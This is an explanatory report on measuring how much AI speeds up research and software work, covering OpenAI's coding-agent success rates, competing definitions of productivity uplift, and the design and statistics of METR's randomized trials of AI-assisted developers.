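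In November, OpenAI published newer estimates with an updated method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied more by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

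The remaining 75% of these coding tasks includes both tasks that agents failed and tasks they completed with help, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats them all as failures. The September and November figures can't separate the two groups, because they cover different months and OpenAI changed its method in between. The 79% also needs care. If most training runs are healthy, an agent that always reported no problem would usually be right, so the share of real problems it catches matters more.

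All these rates are much lower than a reader might expect from METR's time horizons of around a week. This is partly because OpenAI's measure excludes any success that involved human intervention, whereas METR's agents work alone and need only a passing score.

### What can move the rate

Nobody times a person doing the delegated tasks, so each task's length is an estimate. One in five of METR's estimates is off by more than a factor of four, while each of OpenAI's length groups spans only a factor of two. If OpenAI's errors are as large as METR's and equally likely in either direction, only about a quarter of the tasks estimated at just under three hours would take between two and four. The groups therefore overlap heavily, so the drop from 46% to 35% understates the effect of length. The estimates could also be biased if they draw on the record of the agent's attempt. A task may look shorter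 if the agent finished it smoothly than if it struggled, which would move successes into the shorter groups.

Uncertain outcomes are a larger problem. In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and did not say how many there were. Suppose it did the same for October, and the classifier determined the outcome of 70 out of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks. An unaided success rate of 46% would then mean about 32 successes. The true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all 30 undetermined tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded without help. The lower part of that range is more plausible, because tasks with clear outcomes are often ones that a program can check, and agents tend to do best on those.

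The hardest problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI cautioned that they may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise does not isolate an improvement in capability. A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that agents always complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, that both kinds would take a person two to four hours, and that researchers delegate 1,000 tasks in each month:

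| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks delegated | 50 | 430 |
| Easy tasks completed (80%) | 40 | 344 |
| Hard tasks delegated | 950 | 570 |
| Hard tasks completed (20%) | 190 | 114 |
| Overall unaided success rate | 23% | 46% |

The overall rate doubles, as in OpenAI's figures, even though the agents have not improved. Grouping the tasks by length does not prevent this, because three hours of watching a training run and three hours of writing serving code fall into the same group.

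There is some evidence of such a shift. OpenAI reported in September that agents' work on monitoring runs and giving technical help had grown notably since January, when research and infrastructure code dominated. If monitoring was already one of the easier kinds of work, this change alone would have raised the overall rate. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower it, so the net effect could be an increase or a decrease. A shift as extreme as the one in the table seems unlikely, and capability has risen on fixed tests over the same months, so some of the increase is probably real, though how much can't be determined from the published rates.

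OpenAI could settle most of this with records it already has. It could calculate the rate for each type of task, then average these rates using the March mix of tasks for both months. In the table, this would give 23% for each month. A stronger check would be to save a random sample of the March tasks, with the code as it stood then, and give them to the October agents. People should also grade a random sample of sessions by hand, including the uncertain ones, to find out how often the classifier is wrong. Anyone judging a similar figure from another developer should ask for at least the average based on a fixed mix of tasks, since it takes almost no work to calculate.

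Even a perfect version of the measure would cover only the work that researchers give to agents. Researchers have little reason to delegate a task they expect an agent to fail at, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. So an unaided rate of 46% doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of research.

### The research intern

In autumn 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted the company would have AI systems able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026. That goal covers well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. OpenAI claims to have reached it, based on its own measurements.

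The success rates only partly support this, because they stop at eight hours. The logistic curve used for METR's time horizons can roughly extend them to longer tasks. The odds of unaided success fall from 0.85 (46 to 54) in the two-to-four-hour group to 0.54 (35 to 65) in the four-to-eight-hour group, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds by about 0.63. Extending that trend to three eight-hour days gives an unaided success rate of about 17%. This estimate extrapolates from only two points and could be far off, but it suggests that in October, a month after the announcement, agents could complete some tasks of that length alone and would fail or need help with most.

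OpenAI's definition allows for that. It requires human direction, so a success with several interventions still counts, and it sets no minimum success rate. It also excludes the ambiguous, self-managed work that Anthropic's respondents listed among Mythos Preview's main weaknesses. Under this definition the claim is probably true but modest, and it is compatible with Anthropic's finding that a comparable model could not replace an entry-level researcher.

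Some of the best supporting evidence comes from changes in how OpenAI's researchers get help. In 2026, attendance fell at office hours where several teams helped colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers seem to be getting answers from agents that they used to get from colleagues. This evidence doesn't depend on a classifier, but it concerns troubleshooting, which is narrower than carrying out a research task. The volume of agent activity is much weaker evidence. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes agents as producing more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced.

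OpenAI has not published how often human interns succeed at the tasks it gives its agents, so the agents' 35% success rate could be better or worse than an intern would manage. Interns also need direction, and they may well fail or ask for help on more than half of the day-long tasks they receive. OpenAI could compare the two by giving a random sample of the agents' tasks to next summer's interns and grading both sets of results the same way.

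## Choosing which kind of uplift to measure

"Twice as productive" can mean that a researcher does the kind of work they did last year in half the time, that this year's work would take twice as long without AI, or that the work is worth twice as much. These measures can differ widely even for the same person in the same week. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* let staff choose answers such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". Some respondents may have counted tasks while others thought about value, and nobody can separate their answers afterwards. Evaluators therefore have to choose a definition before collecting data.

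### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR distinguishes three measures of uplift because people change what they work on once they have AI. Old tasks are the ones people would do on a typical day without AI. New tasks are the ones they choose when AI is available, including any they still do without it.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
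- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the worth of what people produce with AI, divided by the worth of what they produce without it, when they can choose their tasks in both cases.

Comparing the value of work done with and without AI requires a unit. If value has a natural measure, such as revenue or the number of papers, *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) takes the ratio of the value with AI to the value without it. Otherwise, it measures uplift as how many times longer people would have to work without AI to do equally well.

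METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours making code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't help with documents, and the engineer still spends four hours a day on each type of work.

| | Done in a day without AI | Done in a day with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at 1 hour each | 4, at 1 hour each |
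| Code changes | 4, at 1 hour each | 8, at half an hour each |

The old tasks take eight hours without AI and six with it, so uplift on them is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, so uplift on them is +50%. To calculate value, METR assumes that a day's work is worth the square root of the product of documents and code changes. With AI, this rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, so uplift in value is +41%. Under this formula, an even split of the day between the two activities is always best, so the engineer has no reason to change it.

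### Why value lies in between

METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the three measures always come in this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Economists have long known the same result from the theory of price indices, which deals with how much better off shoppers are when some goods get cheaper. We can derive it from the engineer's day alone.

With AI, the engineer could finish the old work in six hours. Working all eight hours in the same proportions would produce a third more of everything, or 5.33 documents and 5.33 code changes, and so a third more value. The engineer chose four documents and eight code changes instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much, which means value rises by at least 33%.

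Without AI, the new work would take 12 hours, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two-thirds of it. The engineer chose to do four documents and four code changes instead, so the old work must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new work. The new work is therefore worth at most 50% more than the old.

Both steps assume that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. They also assume that a third more of everything is worth a third more. The second assumption often fails in research, since the tenth repetition of an experiment is usually worth less than the second. If returns diminish quickly enough, uplift in value can fall below uplift on old tasks.

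Mistaken beliefs can reverse the order too. Suppose the engineer wrongly thinks that AI speeds up work on documents, and moves two hours a day from code changes to documents. The day now yields six documents and four code changes, which would take 10 hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is 10 ÷ 8, or +25%, which is less than the +33% on old tasks, and value rises by only 22%. According to Kwa (2026), developers in a METR trial in early 2025 made a similar mistake, thinking AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. METR adds that people may use a tool today mainly to learn it for later, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks.

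### Larger speedups widen the range

In METR's more extreme example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. A document still takes one hour, and the engineer still splits the day evenly. The engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change without AI, and four of each with it.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 ÷ (4 + 0.8) | +67% |
| Value | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | +124% |
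| New tasks | (4 + 20) ÷ 8 | +200% |

The gap between the highest and lowest figures grows from 17 percentage points with a twofold speedup to 133 with a fivefold one, so the choice of definition matters more as agents improve.

Where value falls within the range depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculates the gain in output when AI makes someone five times as fast at tasks that take up 10% of their time:

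| How the two kinds of work combine | If 10% is the share before AI | If 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in fixed proportions | 8.7% | 40% |
| Time shares stay constant | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Fairly easy to substitute | 40% | 8.7% |

A claim such as "five times faster on a tenth of our work" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the tenth was measured. An evaluator who records each task's share of the work before and after the speedup can estimate how substitutable the work is, and use that to estimate the gain. The estimate is less reliable for large speedups, because people may start substituting only once a task becomes very quick.

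Combining a time share from old tasks with a speedup from new ones can also mislead. METR discusses a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They took the share of work affected, 11%, from a standard list of occupational tasks, and the time saving, 80%, from conversations in which people had chosen to use Claude. Claude may well write a memo from supplied material five times as fast as a person, but the same category includes the memos people used to write, which may have needed much that Claude couldn't supply. If people shift towards the memos Claude does best, the speedup in the conversations can be very large while the gain in value is tiny. An evaluator would face the same problem with a category as broad as "data analysis".

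### Cadillac tasks

METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a task that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison, in which AI makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota instead of making all cars cheaper. Someone who would have bought the Toyota gets a better car, but hasn't gained the difference between the old prices.

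Cunningham's research example is a literature review. A researcher might spend five minutes of each eight-hour day having ChatGPT do a review that would take eight hours by hand. Without AI, the full day's work would take almost 16 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 1.99x. If the researcher did no such reviews before, and AI helps with nothing else, uplift on old tasks is 1x.

The researcher's choices put bounds on the value of a daily review. It must be worth at least the five minutes of other work it displaces, but less than eight hours, or the researcher would already have been doing it by hand. Uplift in value could therefore be anywhere from 1x to 1.99x. To narrow this range, an evaluator could follow Cunningham's suggestion to add an artificial delay to the tool and observe which tasks people drop. If the researcher gave up the reviews once they took 20 minutes, they were worth about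 20 minutes of other work, and uplift in value was only about 1.03x.

Kwa's examples from METR include drawing a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such work may be a substantial part of the total at Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and found that 27% of the work they did with Claude, including building interactive data dashboards, would not have happened otherwise. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so this extra work was roughly 16% of everything they did.

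That is an upper limit on the share of Cadillac tasks, because some of the extra work is valuable. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had evidently not thought the errors worth four years of an engineer's time, but fixing them could easily have been worth several months, so the gain should be counted as more than zero but less than the full four years.

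### Four meanings of a company's multiplier

A claim about a whole company also has to specify what would make up for losing AI. Ryan Greenblatt distinguished four notions of uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026:

- **Serial labor acceleration** is the factor by which the company would have to speed up its staff, in everything they do, to manage equally well without AI.
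- **Parallel labor acceleration** is the factor by which it would have to enlarge its staff, with people of similar skills and knowledge, to manage equally well without AI.
- **Current work acceleration** is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **The fraction of work done by AI** is a share, such as the percentage of lines of code that a model wrote.

Current work acceleration is uplift on new tasks for the whole company. Serial labor acceleration measures the value of AI's help in terms of working speed, and parallel labor acceleration measures it in numbers of people. The parallel figure is higher for the same amount of help because extra people are less useful than extra speed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, which can't double its productivity in ten minutes however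 many engineers join, because the engineers have to identify, build and test each round of improvements before starting the next.

A hypothetical team of ten researchers shows how far the figures can diverge. Without AI, they spend 200 hours a week on code and 200 on planning, meetings and reading results. AI doubles their speed on that code and doesn't help with the rest. With AI, they still spend 200 hours on the rest, but they spend 160 on the same kind of code and 40 on dashboards and extra analyses that would take 800 hours without AI. Their managers think these extras are worth 80 hours of unaided work. Suppose also that doubling the staff would make the team only 1.41 times as fast, so that matching a speedup by hiring would mean multiplying the staff by the square of that speedup.

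| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 400 ÷ (200 + 100) | 1.33x |
| Serial labor acceleration | (200 + 320 + 80) ÷ 400 | 1.5x |
| Parallel labor acceleration | 1.5 × 1.5 | 2.25x |
| Current work acceleration | (200 + 320 + 800) ÷ 400 | 3.3x |
| Fraction of code written by AI | Count of lines | 90% |

The team could honestly report any of these. The last is the easiest to misread, because readers may infer a tenfold speedup if people write only a tenth of the code. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, which a reader could similarly misread as agents doing 76% of the work.

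Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has this ambiguity. It reported that technical staff put their productivity uplift at around 4x compared with no AI, but did not specify which kind of uplift it meant. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial labor acceleration was about 1.55x. If it were 4x, Greenblatt would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

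In June, Anthropic explained that respondents to a March poll had estimated their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Taken literally, this is close to uplift on old tasks. Under METR's ordering, uplift in value would then be at least 4x, which Greenblatt considers very unlikely. METR (2026) suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about their new tasks instead. Respondents could also have kept the same projects but shifted towards the parts where AI helps most. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered the definition carefully.

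### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Measure | Studies that can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI on a fixed backlog | Uplift on old tasks | Trials on tasks that people chose without AI in mind |
| How much a sudden loss of AI would disrupt current work | Current work acceleration | Work records, with estimates of the time without AI |
| Whether AI is speeding up research enough to matter for safety | Serial labor acceleration | Surveys and interviews, checked against uplift on old and new tasks |
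| How many people could replace the AI | Parallel labor acceleration | Surveys of managers and staff |
| How much AI-written work needs oversight | Fraction of work done by AI | Telemetry, the records that tools produce automatically |

For a safety threshold like Anthropic's, serial labor acceleration is the most useful of these, because forecasters can combine it with computing power to estimate the pace of progress. No experiment measures it directly, since nobody can make a company's staff work 1.5 times as fast at everything. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the definition and have thought about it than an unbiased sample of staff. That should reduce confusion but could introduce a selection effect, because people who think a lot about AI forecasting may share assumptions about how fast AI is advancing. Questions that separate speed from value would help with either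 group.

A trial measures uplift on old tasks only if people choose the tasks as they would without AI. METR thinks the tasks in its 2025 trials probably fell between the old mix and the new one. As participants get used to AI, the tasks they bring to a trial will probably move further towards the new mix, so measured uplift could rise from one trial to the next even if the tools don't improve. An evaluator could reduce this problem by asking participants to list the tasks they would choose if they had AI and the tasks they would choose if they didn't, and running the trial on tasks from both lists. The two results would give a range for uplift in value, if participants judge well how much AI helps them.

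Another way to estimate uplift on old tasks is to time people using AI on tasks that others have already completed without it. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends METR's time-horizon tasks for this. METR already has human times for them, so nobody would have to work without AI. But this would compare different people, and METR's mostly self-contained tasks may not resemble what a particular team used to do.

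Current work acceleration measures only the short-run effect of losing AI. If the invented team lost its tools tomorrow, the work it now does in a week would take 3.3 weeks. Within a few weeks it would probably stop making the dashboards, and the loss would then be closer to the 1.5x that the work was really worth.

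## Running a randomized trial of AI assistance

In a randomized trial, experimenters flip a coin for each task to decide whether the developer may use AI. The flip doesn't depend on how hard the task is, so the times for tasks done without AI give a rough estimate of how long the other tasks would have taken without it.

METR ran a trial of this kind in early 2025 and published the procedure in unusual detail. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. The tools are long out of date, but most of the design is still worth copying.

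### Recruiting developers and listing tasks

METR wanted to observe people doing their normal work, so it recruited developers who maintain large open-source projects. It found them through professional networks, online forums and public records of contributors to popular projects. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, and 16 were included in the results. METR excluded three others who had started, two because their projects had paused development and one for widespread use of AI on tasks where it was forbidden. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

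METR paid participants $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues considered a bonus for each finished task but thought it might encourage them to split up tasks or lower their standards. Hourly pay gives participants little reason to hurry, but this applies equally with and without AI, so it shouldn't distort the comparison much.

Each developer then listed work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, ideally in pieces of two hours or less. For every task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. They also rated their experience with that type of task and how much documentation they would have to look up.

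Fixing the task list before randomization prevents AI from changing what counts as a task. Earlier field experiments found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code or code changes. AI can raise both counts even when developers get no more work done, for example if they submit the same work in smaller pieces.

However, developers choose which tasks go on the list, and they can leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial underestimates uplift. This problem was so severe in METR's later trial that METR considered its estimate unreliable.

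### Assigning and timing the work

METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task, and the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. On an AI-allowed task, they could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. The trial therefore measures the effect of having access to AI, which is usually what an employer or a safety evaluator wants to know. In the screen recordings that METR's labelers examined, developers sent no prompts to a model on about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks, and they broke the rules by using AI on 3 of the 54 AI-forbidden tasks. Both behaviors make the two groups more alike, so the effect of using AI could be somewhat larger than the measured effect.

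Randomizing tasks instead of people means that every developer works both with and without AI, so an unusually fast developer lowers the average time in both conditions. If METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, one or two fast people in either group could have changed the result.

Developers reported their active working time in two parts, before and after other developers reviewed their code. The time after review is needed because AI could speed up the first draft but leave more for reviewers to send back. Work after review averaged 15 minutes with AI allowed and nine without, a difference that could be due to chance. Because people can misreport their time, METR also asked the developers to record their screens. On tasks with suitable recordings, the estimated slowdown was 24% using the developers' reported times and 25% using the recordings.

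METR let developers choose the order of their tasks, and Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, argues that this can bias the estimate even when the assignment is random. Someone who does the no-AI tasks first, while still fresh, will make AI look slow. Developers may also get faster as they learn the tool. None of them reported ordering their tasks this way, but METR couldn't rule it out. An evaluator could avoid the problem by randomizing the order too, but that would make the work less natural, and urgent bugs might have to wait.

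### Estimating the effect

To estimate how much AI changed completion times, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. AI is 1 if the developer was free to use it and 0 otherwise. ε is the effect of everything else, such as an unexpected bug. e^β is the time with AI allowed divided by the time without it. The trial found a β of about 0.175, and e^0.175 is 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

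Logarithms are useful here because AI is more likely to change task times by a percentage than by a fixed number of minutes. A tool that cuts task times by a fifth saves four minutes on a 20-minute task and 48 minutes on a four-hour one, but on a logarithmic scale the two savings are equal. Logarithms also prevent a few very long tasks from dominating the estimate.

The developers' forecasts can be used to correct for chance differences in difficulty between the tasks where AI was allowed and those where it was not. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, partly because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. This correction is safe because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not have affected them. Correcting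 for the length of the finished code instead would be riskier, because using AI may have changed that length.

Forecasts also reduce the number of tasks a trial needs. Their correlation with the actual times was about 0.6. If the correlation was similar on the logarithmic scale, the forecasts explained about 36% of the variation, and a trial without them would need over one and a half times as many tasks to be equally precise. Making two forecasts per task takes a developer about a minute, much less time than doing more tasks.

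### What people believed

METR compared the result with four sets of estimates. Two came from the developers, one before the work and one after. The other two came from economists and machine-learning experts, whom METR paid more for greater accuracy.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
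| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more | 0.84x |

None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. The developers barely changed their minds after doing the tasks, although many had spent dozens of hours on them.

The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect is better established than the slowdown. METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the change in time as 2% to 39% more, so the true slowdown could be negligible. But even if AI added only 2%, the developers were far off in thinking it had saved 20%. METR (2025) considered making this gap its headline finding, since it also seems likelier than the slowdown to hold in other settings, but decided that doing so would underplay the slowdown it had measured.

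The developers' two estimates aren't perfectly comparable. Beforehand, they forecast minutes for each task, and afterwards they gave a single factor for all their work. Some answered weeks after finishing and may have been recalling how the work felt more than how long it took. This could explain part of the error, but surveys that ask staff how much AI has helped them over the past few months rely on much the same kind of recollection.

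Developers were much better at judging which tasks AI would help with than at estimating how much it would help overall. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast it would save at least a third of their time, and on other tasks the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. A manager could therefore reasonably ask developers where AI is most useful, even if their estimates of the overall benefit are badly wrong.

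### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

Much of the evidence concerns how well the developers knew their projects. They lost more time on familiar types of task and on tasks they could do without looking anything up, where AI had little to add. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years, such as why an odd line of code must stay for old data to keep working. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complicated projects, where it sometimes made unrelated changes that they had to find and remove.

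Unreliable AI output also took up developers' time. Most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, usually with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

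These delays don't explain why the developers kept using AI when they were free to stop. The fifth explanation that METR supports is over-optimism, since people who think a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop using it. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. A few said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. METR could not tell how much this contributed. But developers who knew that AI was slowing them down would not have reported a 20% time saving, so misjudgment must be at least part of the explanation.

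Several flaws could have produced a false slowdown, but they had little effect on the result. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor did not cause the slowdown. A few developers left assigned tasks unfinished, which could bias the result if they gave up on the hardest no-AI tasks, but those who finished everything still took 21% longer with AI. METR also had to estimate review times for the 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study. When it tried extreme assumptions about those times in each direction, the slowdown ranged from 14% to 23%.

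AI might also have led people to do more on each task. The developers wrote longer code with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. However, those who said their tasks had grown in scope lost less time than the others, when they should have lost more if extra work explained the slowdown.

All of this evidence is weaker than the overall result. The trial had barely enough tasks to detect one average effect, and each explanation depends on comparing smaller groups within it. Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative and warn against relying on any single piece of it.

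### Inexperience and the participants' accounts

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial, and METR gave them only a basic introduction during a 30-minute call. Mowshowitz, in *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, calls this inexperience by far the strongest counterargument to the study. If inexperience were the main cause, though, the developers should have improved with practice. METR found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. Mowshowitz accepts that this still needs explaining and wants the trial repeated with more experienced users.

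Someone who had advised METR on the statistics commented on Mowshowitz's post that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end. This is weak evidence, because the same developers had misjudged whether AI was helping them. The commenter's stronger point was that the expert forecasters predicted a large speedup even though METR had told them that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor. If inexperience caused the slowdown, the forecasters failed to anticipate it.

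METR's trial had too few experienced Cursor users to show whether long practice with the tool helps. The paper identified only one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that person took about 25% less time with AI, which suggested that practice might help. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study, and AI had slowed that person down. Counting both, the estimated effect of AI on experienced users' time is about zero.

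Quentin Anthony did best of the participants, taking 38% less time with AI. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Anthony was one of four participants whom AI sped up, and blamed the general slowdown on people treating the models as a "magic bullet". Interviewed for DX's *Unpacking METR findings*, Anthony described the other participants as solid developers and said the bigger issue was that some tasks don't suit current models.

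Individual results like this one are very uncertain. For a developer with 15 tasks, about the average in the trial, an estimate of 38% less time would have a 95% interval from about 67% less to 16% more. The best result among 16 developers is also likely to be partly luck. The score is therefore weak evidence for Anthony's advice, though the advice may well be good.

Not all of the participants were new to AI. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Burckhardt describes being an early adopter who had access to a private test version of OpenAI's models in 2020. Burckhardt helps maintain stdlib, a programming library whose developers contributed 39 of the trial's 246 tasks. In the account's subtitle, Burckhardt asks whether they had been "feeling fast, but working slow".

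METR largely agrees with the objection that these developers knew their code unusually well, and considers the results compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The objection limits what the result applies to but doesn't suggest the measurement was wrong.

### How many tasks a trial needs

The published interval contains enough information to plan another trial. On the logarithmic scale, it runs from log 1.02 to log 1.39, or from 0.02 to 0.33. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.31 ÷ 3.92, or 0.079. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is also

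s × √(1/136 + 1/110) = 0.128 × s

where s is the residual spread, meaning the typical size of ε. This gives an s of about 0.62. Roughly two-thirds of tasks therefore take between 0.54 and 1.86 times as long as the equation predicts, a very wide range even after accounting for the forecasts.

For a trial with equal numbers of tasks in each condition, the total number needed is

N = 4 × s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

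Here d is the effect to detect, on the logarithmic scale. The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. An uplift of 1.1x has a d of log 1.1, or 0.0953, so N is 4 × 0.62² × 2.8² ÷ 0.0953², or about 1,300 tasks. (If "10% faster" means 10% less time, the answer is about 1,100.)

| True uplift | Tasks needed |
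|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1,300 |
| 1.25x | 240 |
| 1.5x | 73 |
| 2x | 25 |

METR's 246 tasks were therefore about enough to detect an uplift of 1.25x. If the true effect was a 19% slowdown, a trial of this size had only about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant result. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, the working time of METR's participants cost about $74,000, and 1,300 tasks would cost about $390,000.

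Large effects take far fewer tasks to detect, but with current tools, knowing only that there is an uplift may not be very useful. A safety evaluator may need to know whether the uplift is closer to 1.5x or 2x. Telling these apart takes about 150 tasks, by the same formula with d = log(2 ÷ 1.5).

### Why grouping by developer raises the number

The 1,300 figure comes from counting every task as a separate piece of evidence, but each developer does several tasks. If AI helps some people more than others, another ten tasks from the same person only improve the estimate of how much it helps that person.

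Suppose the average uplift is 1.1x, but developers differ, so that about two-thirds of them have an uplift between 0.9x and 1.34x. This is a spread of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. With k developers and N tasks in total, the squared standard error of the average becomes

4s² ÷ N + 0.2² ÷ k

Adding tasks reduces only the first term. Detecting a 1.1x speedup with 80% power requires a standard error of 0.034 or less. With 16 developers, the second term alone contributes 0.05, so no number of tasks would be enough. At 15 tasks per developer, the trial would need about 1,850 tasks from 123 developers.

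An evaluator who cares only about the people in the trial, such as a company testing its whole research team, can ignore the second term. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to generalize to other developers. Becker and colleagues calculated their interval in several ways. Standard methods that allow for grouping gave similar results, but a method that also treated the 16 developers as a random sample gave a somewhat wider interval. The published interval starts at 2%, so a slightly wider one could include zero. The estimate of how much developers differ is also poor, because it comes from only 16 people.

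Giving AI to some developers and withholding it from others would require even more tasks. It would prevent people from choosing tasks according to whether they expected to have AI, but METR notes that such a design has less statistical power. Differences in speed between people no longer cancel out, so the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per developer and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that comes from differences between developers. With 15 tasks each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.4, so 1,300 tasks become about 3,200 from more than 200 developers. METR found that differences between developers explained little once it had accounted for their forecasts, so ρ may be lower than this. An evaluator could estimate it from a small pilot before choosing a design.

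### What the trial never showed

The trial tested the AI tools of early 2025 on the maintenance of established software. It did not show that AI slowed down most developers at the time, as Becker and colleagues state. They add that better prompts, more computation per task or a model adapted to each project might have produced a speedup even then.

The trial covered software maintenance rather than AI research. At least 40 of the 246 tasks came from machine-learning libraries such as scikit-learn and Hugging Face's Transformers, but these were also maintenance tasks. The developers were not choosing research directions or interpreting experiments. A software task ends when the project accepts the code, whereas an experiment can succeed by showing that an idea doesn't work. In a similar trial in a research team, the evaluator would therefore have to define a finished task before the coin flip.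 Otherwise, researchers with AI might stop at a different point from those without it.

The result is even less informative about current models. The developers did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, when AI could complete tasks in METR's tests that take people one or two hours. It can now complete ones that take people about a work week. Becker and colleagues already had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of the required code alone, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Developers had to fix these problems, so an agent could do much of a task without saving them time. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

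## Repairing the trial when participants will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as open-source developers were adopting coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. As before, they described each task in advance, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on it. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

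| Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

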